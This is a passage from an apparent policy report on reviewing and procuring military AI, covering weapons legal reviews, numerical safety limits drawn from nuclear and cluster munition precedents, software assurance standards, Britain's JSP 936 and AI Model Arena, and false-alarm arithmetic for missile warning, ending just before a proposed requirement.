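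Some changes should trigger a review regardless of test scores. These include a new type of target, a new region, a different underlying model, and permission to act where the system previously only recommended. A serious incident in the field should also trigger a review, since tests on old images can't show how the system handles an enemy's new decoys.

Repeating the review does not solve the problem of untested conditions. The directive calls for tests against "adaptive adversaries" and an analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", but testers cannot know which surprises they missed. A cautious reviewer can approve the weapon only for specified conditions, such as use in daylight, in open country and against five known radar models. The commander then has to recognise when those conditions no longer hold, which is difficult if fog arrives after launch.

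### Reviews at wartime speed

Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology programme, runs the online marketplace that Goussac and Boulanin describe. Products on it reportedly go through a legal and ethical review, but few details of it are public. To judge the review, an outsider would need to know who conducts it, whether the reviewers test the product or only read the maker's documents, how many products fail, and whether a software update triggers a new review. Article 36 binds Ukraine even in wartime, but it does not require Ukraine to answer these questions publicly.

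The checks probably have to be brief or selective, given the workload alone. According to CSIS, Ukraine has around 400 types of drone in service and uses up hundreds of thousands of drones a month. The marketplace lists more than 1,000 products, though not all are weapons. If each product took one lawyer a week, reviewing them all once would occupy about 20 lawyers for a year. Delay also leads to deaths when a unit is under attack. Front-line use quickly shows whether a drone flies, resists jamming and hits the target its pilot chose. It is much weaker evidence of whether an autonomous drone mistakes civilians for soldiers, because often nobody can inspect the strike site.

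The Pentagon has begun to shorten reviews even though it doesn't face an emergency like Ukraine's. In a memo of 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the services to speed up approval of counter-drone weapons. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a copy of the Pentagon's announcement, gives the deadline for legal reviews as "generally within 10 days" of receiving the necessary information. Services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Officials are to grant interim approval when tests indicate low or manageable risk.

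Most of this is reasonable for weapons that defend bases against machines, and the directive already exempts many such weapons from senior review. Sharing test results avoids duplicate work, and the ten days do not start until the reviewer has the information. The incentives are more troubling, because an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a corrected version of 5 November tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The corrected version also drops a sentence under which a Pentagon lawyer would have helped coordinate a fielding review. The Pentagon did not immediately explain the change. If the same approach spread to offensive weapons, reviewers would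 have to justify any doubts under time pressure, which would make approval the easier choice.

### What the reviews can do against a catastrophe

Both procedures work best against a weapon that is plainly unlawful or badly made. The senior review also addresses part of the danger of losing control, by requiring ways to deactivate the weapon, protection against tampering, and limits on where and for how long it attacks. But it excludes cyber capabilities, which is a serious gap. An AI agent that breaks into a foreign network would fall outside the directive even if a soldier had launched it, though other Pentagon rules may still require a legal check.

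Both reviews largely omit escalation. A military radar is a lawful target, even if it also warns of nuclear attack. The directive defines an unintended engagement as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack. If a commander deliberately strikes such a radar on the software's advice, the engagement is lawful and intended, and the software has worked as designed, so neither review would necessarily find a fault in the software. The reviews also don't limit how many copies of an approved drone a military may launch at once.

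The senior review already involves people who could ask about escalation, but the directive doesn't require them to. The review's working group includes the Joint Staff's directorate for strategy, plans and policy, and the under secretary for policy has to approve every case. The Pentagon could add an item to the list for fielding that requires staff to assess how a nuclear-armed opponent would interpret the weapon's use, its malfunction and its use in large numbers. That would improve decisions on the weapons that reach senior review, but it wouldn't affect Maven unless the Pentagon also changed the definition.

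The directive also calls on the services to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting mission aims, but it doesn't define those levels numerically. The research under secretary is supposed to oversee the creation of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive contains none. Until someone sets them, two reviewers can reach opposite decisions from the same test results without breaking the rules.

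## Numerical safety limits in earlier weapons purchases

The Pentagon put no numerical safety limits in Directive 3000.09, but it has set them for other weapons. In 1968 it limited the probability that a nuclear weapon would explode by accident, and that limit still applies. In 2008 it limited the share of a cluster munition's bomblets that could fail to explode, but it withdrew that limit thirteen months before it was due to take effect. Software engineers in aviation and defence specify how much checking a product needs rather than how rarely it may fail.

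### The 1968 limits on accidental nuclear explosions

In the early 1950s, US crews kept a bomb's nuclear material apart from the rest of the weapon until shortly before use, so a crash posed no risk of a nuclear explosion. Later in the decade, designers moved to sealed weapons with the material already inside. Weaver, an engineer at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, describes the consequences in *One in a Million, Given the Accident*. In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two bombs. In one, the break-up and fall damaged or activated three of the four safety mechanisms. A Sandia engineer later wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. Shorted wires and human error had left the same kind of switch enabled on other flights.

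Nuclear weapons of the 1960s had a numerical safety limit, but it was ambiguous. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) quotes a typical requirement that the probability of a premature nuclear detonation from random component failure not exceed one in a million. The requirement didn't specify whether the limit applied per weapon, per year or to the whole stockpile. Carl Walske chaired the committee that linked the Pentagon to the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that built the weapons. He saw that if the limit applied to each weapon, a stockpile of 10,000 would have a combined risk of about one in 100, which nobody in authority could accept.

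Walske's letter of 14 March 1968 set more exact limits. The probability that component malfunctions cause a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed:

- one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime, in normal storage and operation;
- one in a million per accident or exposure to abnormal conditions, such as a fire or crash;
- one in 10,000 for a missile warhead between launch and its final arming signal.

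The first two limits apply to a warhead before launch and to a bomb before the pre-arming signal. A related rule requires that if a detonation of the weapon's conventional explosive starts at a single point, as it might in a crash, the chance of a nuclear explosion must be below one in a million.

At one in a billion per weapon, the combined risk for 10,000 weapons falls to one in 100,000. Accidents add to that risk. If thirty accidents in a decade each involved two weapons, the limit of one in a million per weapon in an accident would allow a combined risk of 60 in a million, or about one in 17,000. The armed forces could therefore reduce the total risk by having fewer accidents as well as buying safer bombs. They ended their airborne alert flights in 1968, after a B-52 carrying four nuclear weapons crashed in Greenland.

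According to a Department of Defense manual, the Pentagon sets numerical safety limits and writes them into each weapon's required characteristics. The Department of Energy, which took over the Atomic Energy Commission's role, applies them during design. Designers therefore know the limits before they start. But the limits cover only malfunctions in the weapon, not a launch that a president orders because of a false warning, which is the main danger of AI in nuclear command.

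### How many tests a small number needs

Suppose that a product fails with probability p on each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance that it passes n trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A buyer who wants 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below p needs enough trials that a product failing at rate p would pass them all no more than 5 per cent of the time. For any confidence level C, the number of failure-free trials is:

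n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

For a 1 per cent limit, ln(0.05) is −2.996 and ln(0.99) is −0.01005, so n is 298.1, which the buyer rounds up to 299. When p is small, n is close to 3 divided by p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without a failure, at 95% confidence | Time needed at 1,000 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | Less than a day |
| 1 in a million | About 3 million | 8 years |
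| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion | 8,200 years |

No one could test three million nuclear bombs by crashing or burning them. The record of real accidents cannot replace such tests, because thirty accidents without a nuclear explosion would show only that the chance of an explosion in any one accident is below about 10 per cent. Even that assumes that all the weapons were alike, but the earliest had separate cores.

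The NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) examined the same problem for aircraft computers in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. To show fewer than one failure in a billion hours, testers would need about three billion hours without a failure. That is 342,000 years on one machine, or 34 years on 10,000 machines. Butler and Finelli also rejected two shortcuts. Extrapolating from the rate at which testers find bugs would itself take an infeasible amount of testing to validate. If several teams write separate programs that vote on each action, engineers still cannot multiply the programs' failure rates to get a combined rate, because the programs may fail on the same inputs.

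### Barriers that engineers could test

Stevens took charge of a new nuclear safety department at Sandia in 1968 and soon came to distrust calculated probabilities. Contractors claimed failure probabilities of one in ten billion or less, which nobody had data to support. His staff tried to list every way an electrical system could fail, using the circuit of an imaginary electric stove as a stand-in for a weapon, and found far too many to analyse.

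They also heated and burned components to see what happened. Circuit boards melted and formed new connections, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. In the W72, a warhead that had just entered production, the plastic around one circuit board charred and began to conduct electricity, so the laboratory had to recall about five finished units and add fuses. Stevens's department switched from asking how a weapon would behave in a fire to asking whether it would behave as they had predicted.

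The resulting design is called Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety. A barrier around the detonators and other critical parts keeps out stray electrical energy. The arming signal can pass the barrier only through a switch called a strong link, which responds to a complex pattern of pulses that a short circuit or fire is extremely unlikely to produce. The weapon does not store this pattern, so someone has to send it from outside. A wrong pattern locks the switch permanently. Since no barrier survives every fire, the design also has a weak link, a part that the weapon needs to explode and that stops working at a temperature well below where the barrier fails.

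These features let engineers argue for a figure of one in a million. If two independent safety subsystems each fail once in 1,000 accidents, both fail together once in a million. Showing a failure rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials, so testing both subsystems takes about 6,000 trials instead of 3 million. The calculation depends on the subsystems being independent. If one accident in 10,000 has a cause that defeats both, the true figure is about one in 10,000, a hundred times worse than claimed. In the North Carolina accident, a single break-up and fall defeated three mechanisms.

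Safety features also made the weapons less acceptable to the military. A nuclear weapon must always work when ordered and never explode otherwise, which Weaver calls the "always/never" problem. Every added switch is another part that can fail in wartime, so the Army objected to one on its missile warheads in the late 1950s.

Walske's letter had predicted that the limits would not increase development time or costs. But almost every weapon in the stockpile of the 1970s needed alterations to fully meet the new design principles, and both the Pentagon and the laboratories were reluctant to pay for them. In 1990, only half of the weapons had the new design. The Pentagon's manual requires improvements only as far as they are "consistent with cost and operational feasibility".

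The nuclear programme also let civilian experts record their dissent. In a 1970 review of the Polaris submarine missile, the Atomic Energy Commission's representative, Richard Shay, warned that a knowledgeable crew member could bypass the metal shields around the launch circuits. Two military members withdrew their support for him after the Navy proposed some fixes. Shay persisted and arranged a demonstration, and the Navy had to make changes that cost millions of dollars.

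Rowan notes in *A Perfect Record* that no nuclear weapon has ever exploded by accident. That record is consistent with Walske's limits but far too short to prove that the weapons meet them. Physical evidence, such as the temperature at which a weak link stops working, is better.

### The 1 per cent rule for cluster munitions

A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of bomblets, and those that do not explode can kill people decades later. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2024), some manufacturers claim failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent, while specialists who clear the bomblets often report 10 to 30 per cent. The age of the bomblets, the air temperature, soft ground and trees all affect the failure rate, so a test on a dry, hard range can understate it.

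In June 2008, Defense Secretary Robert Gates signed a policy allowing US forces, after 2018, to use only cluster munitions that left less than 1 per cent of their bomblets unexploded. Until then, using less reliable types required a combatant commander's approval. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Embraces Cluster Munitions* (2017), the policy would have removed all but a tiny fraction of cluster munitions from the active stockpile.

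Testing 299 bomblets without a failure shows a failure rate below 1 per cent only if the bomblets fail independently. Bomblets from one shell share the same batch, flight and patch of ground, so they may not. With nine bomblets to a shell, a buyer could test 306 bomblets by firing 34 shells. In the worst case, the bomblets in each shell all work or all fail together, so the buyer has only 34 independent trials. If none of them fails, that shows only that the rate is below about 8 per cent.

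A limit on the failure rate also doesn't limit the total number of unexploded bomblets, which depends on how many weapons commanders fire. US and British forces used about 1.8 to 2 million bomblets in the first three weeks of the 2003 Iraq war. A 1 per cent failure rate would have left about 18,000 to 20,000 unexploded, far fewer than the 180,000 to 600,000 implied by the rates that clearance specialists report.

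The rule never took full effect. On 30 November 2017, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan replaced it with a policy that has no deadline. Combatant commanders may approve less reliable munitions in extreme situations, and the Pentagon keeps its old stock until it has enough replacements. Inside Defense's *DOD to retain stockpiles of 'relatively safe' cluster munitions* quotes a Pentagon spokesman as saying that removing the old stock would have created a "critical capability gap". The Pentagon had given itself ten years to comply, but Shanahan acknowledged in his memo that it had underinvested in replacements for several years, which partly explains the gap.

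The Congressional Research Service describes the 2008 requirement as "unwaiverable". Commanders could not grant exceptions to it, although a deputy secretary could cancel it by memo.

The standard for new purchases remains, but in a weaker form. New cluster munitions must meet the 1 per cent limit or have advanced features that reduce the danger from unexploded bomblets. The War Zone's *Here’s What You Need to Know* reports that a system to disarm or destroy the weapon within 15 minutes is enough.

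### An outright ban and a law with waivers

Other governments abandoned the idea of an acceptable failure rate. Norway led separate negotiations because talks under the CCW, where states now discuss autonomous weapons, had made little progress. The resulting Convention on Cluster Munitions opened for signature in December 2008 and bans the use, production, transfer and stockpiling of these weapons. According to *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* (Cluster Munition Coalition, 2025), the convention also requires states that join to destroy their stockpiles within eight years and clear contaminated land within ten.

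The treaty exempts munitions with fewer than ten bomblets only if each bomblet also weighs more than four kilograms, can detect and engage a single target, and has electronic means to destroy and deactivate itself.

Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) reports 112 states parties and no confirmed use by any of them since governments adopted the treaty in May 2008. That record is better than the US policy's, although states that expected to need the weapons mostly stayed out. The United States, Russia, China, Israel and Ukraine have not joined, and Lithuania left in March 2025. Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people in 2025.

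The ban also affected manufacturers in countries outside the treaty. Textron, the last US producer of cluster munitions, announced in August 2016 that it would stop making its Sensor Fuzed Weapon, citing falling orders and the difficulty of getting political approval for exports. Stigma and lost customers can therefore end production without a domestic ban, but the United States later started buying cluster munitions again. Basmaci and Chappell's *Recommit to Restraint in U.S. Cluster Munitions Policy* reports that in September 2025 the Pentagon gave Tomer, an Israeli state-owned company, a contract worth up to $829.1 million for a new cluster shell with nine bomblets. In December, the Army began looking for US companies that could make 30,000 a year. Basmaci and Chappell oppose the purchase and want Congress to establish the failure rates of the munitions the United States holds.

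US law also restricts exports of cluster munitions that fail more than 1 per cent of the time, but the president can override the restriction. President Biden did so at least seven times to supply Ukraine. In August 2026, the State Department told Congress about a planned delivery of almost 50,000 more US-made cluster munitions, according to Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026* (2026). The statute did not stop the transfers, but it has outlasted the Pentagon's policy and requires a new presidential decision for each exception.

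### Matching the work to the harm

Since nobody can test software to one failure in a billion hours, software safety standards mostly specify the work that engineers must do. MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's 2012 system safety standard, starts with the severity of the worst possible accident. For hardware, engineers combine severity with probability. The probability of software failure is hard to estimate, so for software they combine severity with the software's degree of control instead. This gives an index from 1 to 5, where 1 requires the most work. The table shows the requirements when the worst accident is "catastrophic".

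| Software's degree of control | Index | Required work |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous or semi-autonomous | 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth |
| Redundant, with independent safeguards | 2 | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; test safety in depth |
| Influential, only informing an operator | 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth |
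| No effect on safety | 5 | No safety-specific work |

If a supplier leaves out work that index 1 requires, the programme manager must record a high risk and then either pay for the work or prepare a formal case for accepting the risk.

The classification is only as accurate as the judgement about who is in control. Software that recommends targets might be classified as "influential" because an officer gives the order, even if the officer has only a minute per target and no independent source of information.

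The severity scale also puts a fault that could kill a mechanic in the same category as a fault that could start a nuclear war, because its highest category, "catastrophic", starts at one death. A buyer concerned with global catastrophe would have to add a higher category with stricter requirements.

DO-178C, a 2011 standard from the aviation standards body RTCA, applies a similar principle to aircraft software. It assigns software to one of five levels according to what a failure could do to the aircraft. Level A, for failures that could cause a crash, has 71 objectives, and someone other than the developer must verify 30 of them. Level D, for failures with minor effects, has 26 objectives. At level A, tests must show that each condition in a program's decisions can change the decision's outcome by itself. Aviation rules aim for no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight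 hours. Compliance with DO-178C provides evidence of how carefully engineers built and checked the program, but the standard includes no claim that level A software achieves that rate.

That evidence is weaker for a neural network. Its code mostly repeats the same multiplications for every input, so a few tests can run nearly every line. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, and engineers cannot trace an individual weight to a written requirement. A supplier could meet the coverage targets and learn little about how the system will respond to an unfamiliar vehicle.

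### Where the arithmetic fails for AI

Running many trials is easier with AI than with bombs. The Pentagon's target is to deploy new models in 30 days. Three million tests in that time come to 100,000 a day, which a computer can manage for image recognition. But the formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. If a supplier makes three million test images by rotating and darkening 1,000 photographs, most of the trials repeat one another. Someone also has to know the correct answer for each image.

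The formula assumes that failures happen by chance, but an opponent can look for them and cause them deliberately. Drone software that mistakes a bus for a missile launcher in one image out of ten million would probably pass the three-million-image test. If an opponent finds the pattern that causes the mistake and paints it on every bus, the failure rate on those buses could approach 100 per cent. Sandia had trouble with deliberate acts too. Stevens set up a group to find acceptable probabilities for nuclear weapon risks, but it stopped work because the question of deliberate unauthorised acts proved so difficult.

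The result also becomes less reliable when conditions change. Three million successful trials in summer provide little evidence about performance in snow. An updated model is a different product, so its count of successful trials restarts at zero unless engineers can show that the update did not affect the tested behaviour. Bombs also change as they age, but the laboratories can take some apart and measure the wear.

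### What an AI buyer can reuse

Independent physical barriers are the most useful precedent, because they limit harm even when nobody can predict what the model will do. A strike drone could require an arming code that its operator sends and the drone does not store. A separate circuit with its own navigation sensor could cut power to the warhead outside the permitted area, and a mechanical timer could disable the warhead after twenty minutes. The AI should be unable to change any of these. Engineers can test each part thousands of times, and the results remain valid for a new version of the model if the barrier's hardware and connections stay the same.

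A second AI model that checks the first is a much weaker barrier. If developers trained both on similar data, the same decoy may fool both, so the buyer cannot treat their failures as independent and multiply the failure rates. Physical barriers have limits too. An opponent could send false navigation signals to defeat a geographical cut-off, and even a working cut-off cannot stop the drone from attacking the wrong vehicle inside the permitted area. A barrier on a weapon also cannot correct bad advice to a commander.

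The buyer also has to set its numbers before purchase. Walske's experience shows that "one in a million" means little until the buyer adds "per accident" or "per lifetime". For AI, the buyer likewise needs to specify the conditions, what counts as a failure, the number of trials and the number of failures allowed. Under the 299-trial rule, a product with a true failure rate of 0.5 per cent, half the limit, has only a 22 per cent chance of passing. Allowing one failure raises the number of trials to 473. If the parties choose between these plans after seeing the results, the 95 per cent confidence no longer holds.

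The Pentagon cancelled the cluster munition rule when it was about to take weapons away from commanders, and it did not need Congress's approval to do so. A limit on AI would face the same pressure if it meant switching off a targeting tool that every command uses. A statute would be harder to withdraw, especially if Congress also funded a replacement, but the export law shows that a statute's effect depends heavily on its waiver terms. If the president can approve exceptions, the limit is a conditional permission, and Congress would at least need to require a public report on each exception.

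## Turning safety, reliability and explainability into testable requirements

A numerical limit protects a buyer only if the rest of the requirement is equally exact. Most governments start from much vaguer language. Goussac and Boulanin compared nine sets of principles for military AI adopted by governments and international bodies between 2019 and 2025, and eight of them call for reliability, safety and security. A supplier cannot fail to meet such a principle until someone defines what counts as failure.

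### Six decisions behind a testable requirement

A buyer has to decide what harm it wants to prevent, how to measure it, how much of it to accept, under what conditions the limit applies, who tests the product on which data, and what happens if the product fails. The table uses illustrative figures to apply these decisions to software that searches drone video for missile launchers.

| Decision | What "the tool shall be reliable" becomes |
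|---|---|
| Harm | The tool reports a civilian vehicle as a missile launcher, and an officer orders a strike on it |
| Measure | The share of civilian vehicles that the tool reports as launchers |
| Threshold | No more than 1 per cent, shown with 95 per cent confidence for each type of vehicle |
| Operating envelope | Daylight, no snow, a named camera, altitudes of 500 to 3,000 metres |
| Tester and data | A government team, using video that the supplier has never seen |
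| Consequence | The ministry rejects that version of the software |

Overall accuracy is a poor measure when the target is rare. If an area contains 10,000 vehicles and 100 of them are launchers, software that never reports a launcher is 99 per cent accurate but useless. Engineers use recall, the share of launchers that the tool finds, and precision, the share of its launcher reports that are correct. A tool that finds 90 of the launchers and mistakes 1 per cent of the other 9,900 vehicles for launchers makes 189 reports, of which 99 are wrong. It meets the threshold in the table, but its precision is 48 per cent. A buyer who wants to prevent wrongful strikes also needs to set a minimum precision for an area with a stated proportion of launchers.

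The threshold can come from the performance of whatever the AI replaces. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024), a directive from Britain's Ministry of Defence, tells project teams to consider whether existing performance targets are still acceptable when AI takes over from software or a person. If they are, the team may argue that the AI is "globally at least equivalent" to what it replaces. That is a sensible starting point, but an equal average can hide a different pattern of errors, because copies of a model all make the same mistake where human analysts would make different ones.

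JSP 936 requires tests across the whole operating envelope, including its edges, and evidence that the system behaves safely outside it. For example, the launcher tool might have to stop reporting and alert the operator when it starts to snow. Someone also has to monitor conditions in service, because a crew can't rely on a limit that holds only in daylight unless they know when the tool is outside its envelope.

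The directive separates training, test and verification data. Developers use training data to build the model and test data to decide when it is good enough. Because developers who keep adjusting a model until it passes can end up fitting it to the test data, a separate team then checks the result with verification data. The directive recommends collecting verification data separately where possible. If a ministry instead divides one day's drone video into three sets, all three have the same weather, camera and vehicles, so a good score is weak evidence that the model will work the next day.

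The buyer should decide the consequence of failing a test before running it, when nobody yet knows which supplier will be hurt, and the contract has to provide the remedy. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), a proposal for US defence systems, would help keep the test result usable. It links each explicit claim about a system to its evidence, such as the origin of the training data or a cybersecurity report, and has staff maintain that evidence while the system is in operation. When the system is updated, staff can then see which claims need new tests.

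### What to publish and what to make mandatory

Goussac and Boulanin want governments to publish their expectations of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documentation requirements and testing protocols. Suppliers could then design for these requirements from the start, which is usually cheaper than changing a finished product. But publishing everything would be a mistake, because suppliers could train on the test images and an opponent could use detailed results to find out when a system fails. A ministry can publish the measure, the method and the general threshold while keeping the images and the list of known weaknesses secret.

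Allenhöfer's scheme for the Lieber Institute makes legal criteria mandatory but only awards extra points for qualities such as robustness and auditability. She argues that if several large buyers used similar criteria, manufacturers would apply them to their whole product range. But for software that influences strikes, a minimum level of robustness and a complete log should also be mandatory, with extra points only for doing better.

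### Britain's directive and the AI Model Arena

Under JSP 936, which covers every British defence project that includes AI, teams must define performance targets for the operating context and show that the system meets them, with a level of confidence that matches the risk. The directive recommends but does not require that teams also state how they will verify each requirement and what performance is acceptable. Each project sets its own numbers.

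The directive acknowledges that requirements for machine learning are difficult to write. In conventional software, engineers can trace a requirement such as "warn the pilot below 500 feet" to particular lines of code. They often can't do this with a trained model, because its behaviour comes from data. The team must then show that the training method and the data requirements together achieve what the original requirement intended. If the remaining uncertainty presents too much risk, the directive bars the ministry from adopting AI for that application. Projects with either of the two highest ethical risk ratings need approval from one of the ministry's most senior civil servants or, in exceptional cases, a minister.

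JSP 936 does not list red lines. Its cover note says the ministry cannot produce a list of acceptable and unacceptable systems because compliance depends on how a system does something, not on what it does. It also says that some concepts might be impossible to deliver responsibly, but that it is much more likely a team could find a way. The directive can therefore make the conditions for permitting a use testable, but a ban on a use has to come from somewhere else.

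The cover note also calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state". Teams that cannot yet meet it should understand the risk and plan how to comply, so failing to meet even a "must" requirement may not stop a purchase. Britain's Military Aviation Authority (2025), which regulates the safety of military flying, gives one reason when it warns that AI may create safety risks that are hard to quantify. It cannot yet prescribe how to resolve them without "architectural mitigation", meaning protection built into the surrounding system. The strong links and weak links in nuclear weapons are an example.

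The Ministry of Defence uses the AI Model Arena to test products before choosing between them. The ministry's *Launching the AI Model Arena* announced the platform in November 2025 as a way to compare up to 100 models at once on performance, reliability, robustness and security. It went live in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*. The Arena is for initial screening, and the ministry plans more comprehensive tests before deployment. Suppliers need more than a good Arena score because the ministry's guidance for industry emphasises evidence about the whole system as well as the model, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

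A competition that opened in September 2026 shows how the Arena works. The Ministry of Defence's *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability* invites suppliers to provide object detection for swarms of autonomous drones operating over land. The ministry assesses suppliers on how their models perform "rather than on written proposals alone". The first stage ran from 16 September to 11 October. Suppliers who progressed then worked with military users on increasingly representative data until 30 October, and a third stage is due in early 2027. The tender website Stotles lists the competition under the same title and puts its value at £2.5 million.

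This is much better than choosing the most persuasive proposal, but the public notice does not give a minimum score. Without one, the best entrant can win even if it isn't good enough for use in a weapon. The Arena also gives suppliers feedback so that they can improve their models. If they can test repeatedly on the same images, their scores will gradually become a worse measure of performance in the field, so the ministry needs fresh data for the final decision.

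The ministry depends on a small market for expertise. Advai, which helped develop the Arena, is also one of five firms that won work worth £17.5 million in total to give the Defence AI Centre buyer-side technical support, according to a December 2025 award notice on Find a Tender. There is no sign of improper influence, and buying this expertise is one way to get independent tests. But a firm that evaluates products for the ministry should not also advise the companies that make them. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026) finds that both supply of and demand for these assurance services are limited, which makes conflicts of interest harder to avoid. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) recommends that the ministry become an "intelligent customer", with enough specialist judgement to tell whether a product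 works.

### The Pentagon's pathway, its toolkit and IEEE 3119

In its Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway of June 2022, the Pentagon promised much of what a contract writer would need. As Goussac and Boulanin describe it, the pathway called for evaluation criteria relevant to military operations, guidance for industry, and standard contract language on independent testing, performance monitoring and what to do when a system cannot be used in line with the Pentagon's ethical principles. In November 2023, the Pentagon's AI office released an online toolkit that helps project teams identify risks, choose measures and monitor the results.

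Parts of this survive in 2026. Directive 3000.09 still refers to the pathway, unless the overdue revision has removed the reference. But the GAO survey suggests some AI projects do not follow the tenets behind it. National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026) asserts that the Pentagon's responsible AI frameworks already shape contract requirements, even where a tender has no specific AI clause, but gives no example. It is unclear how much of the promised standard language officials have used.

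The same article lists questions that US evaluators now ask, including what data the supplier will train on and whether it can guarantee that the system will not "hallucinate", or invent information, in critical situations. No honest supplier could guarantee that for a large language model. An error rate on a defined set of questions would be more useful, and a contractor that overstates a model's accuracy risks liability under the False Claims Act, the main US law against defrauding the government.

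Technical testing seems to be doing better than the ethical framework around it. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* reports that the Pentagon and the US intelligence director's office want a common system for running reproducible tests on any supplier's AI against government-defined benchmarks. Intelligence Community News' *CDAO posts computer vision CSO* describes an undated solicitation from the Pentagon's AI office for computer-vision tools that report precision and recall on data withheld from training and record where each model came from. A buyer could use both for a safety requirement, but depending on which benchmarks the government writes, they could just as easily measure only speed and usefulness.

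Outside defence, the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 3119, a voluntary standard for public bodies that buy AI, in 2025. It covers the process from defining the problem to monitoring the contract. A ministry could use it to check that nobody has skipped a step, but would still have to choose its own measures and thresholds for a weapon.

There is little evidence that any of these regimes has changed what a military bought. The evidence is strongest for the Arena, because measured performance affects which suppliers progress, but the ministry has not announced a winner of the drone competition. Announcing one would not show that the test changed the outcome unless the ministry also disclosed who would have won on written proposals. There is no public case of a military rejecting a product, or a supplier redesigning one, because of JSP 936, the US pathway or IEEE 3119. Secrecy may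 hide such cases, but ministries could still publish how many products they tested, how many failed, and how many of those they bought anyway.

### A false-alarm requirement for missile warning

Missile warning is a hard test of the method, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose an AI aid examines 1,000 ambiguous events a year, such as fires, reflections and civilian rocket launches, and wrongly classifies 0.1 per cent of them as an attack. The aid detects 99 per cent of real attacks, and the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 each year. The probability that an alarm is real is:

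P = (a × d) / (a × d + N × f)

Here a is the expected number of attacks a year (0.001), d is the detection rate (0.99), N is the number of ambiguous events a year (1,000) and f is the false-positive rate (0.001). The aid produces 0.00099 true alarms and one false alarm a year, so P is 0.00099 divided by 1.00099, or about 0.1 per cent. About 999 in 1,000 alarms are therefore false, even though the aid correctly classifies 999 in 1,000 harmless events.

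To raise P to about 50 per cent, the supplier would have to cut the false-positive rate to one in a million. Proving that with 95 per cent confidence takes about three million events without an error, or 3,000 years of records at 1,000 events a year. Proving a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 error-free events, or three years of records. The buyer can therefore require the aid to meet the lower standard, but has to get the rest of the protection elsewhere.

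A second source, such as a radar, could provide that protection. If the radar independently confirms one in 1,000 of the aid's false alarms and 99 per cent of its true alarms, the combined system produces one confirmed false alarm in 1,000 years.

| Warning system | Confirmed false alarms | Chance that a confirmed alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| AI aid alone, 1 false positive in 1,000 events | 1 a year | 0.1% |
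| AI aid alone, 1 false positive in a million events | 1 in 1,000 years | About 50% |
| AI aid at 1 in 1,000, plus an independent radar | 1 in 1,000 years | About 50% |
| The same, but 1% of the aid's false alarms also fool the radar | 1 in 91 years | 8% |

The last row shows that if 1 per cent of the aid's false alarms share a cause with a false radar detection, confirmed false alarms become eleven times as frequent. Testers cannot establish that the aid and the radar fail independently just by counting false alarms. To show that the radar wrongly confirms fewer than 1 per cent of the aid's false alarms, they would need 299 false alarms with no radar confirmation, which would take about three centuries at one a year. They can provoke more false alarms by feeding the aid altered data, but the main evidence for independence has to come from the design, including separate physical principles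 and separate models.

A second sensor also can't correct a misunderstanding about a real object. In January 1995, Russian operators detected a Norwegian research rocket and passed on a warning that it might be a US missile. A second sensor would have correctly confirmed that a rocket was in the air. Distinguishing it from an attack required other information, such as its path, the number of rockets and the launch notice that Norway had sent in advance. Requiring two sources also lowers the combined detection rate from 99 to 98 per cent. That reduction is reasonable for a state whose submarines could retaliate even after a surprise attack, but a state without such forces may not accept it.

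The aid's stated confidence needs its own requirement. JSP 936 notes that developers may have to over-represent rare classes in training data so that a model learns to recognise them. If half of the training examples are attacks, a model's "97 per cent" means the evidence favours an attack by about 32 to 1. In this example, only about one event in a million is an attack, so the corrected probability is about 32 in a million, or 0.003 per cent. An officer who passes on the uncorrected figure would overstate the probability of an attack by a factor of about 30,000.

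The correction depends on the political situation. In a crisis with a 1 in 100 chance of attack within a week, the aid would produce about 0.019 false alarms and 0.0099 true ones that week, so about a third of alarms would be real. The aid should therefore display how strongly the sensor data support an attack, separately from any assumption about how likely one was beforehand. Otherwise the leaders' fears could be counted twice, once in the software and again when they interpret the result.

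A requirement for such an aid could read as follows. No government has adopted this wording.

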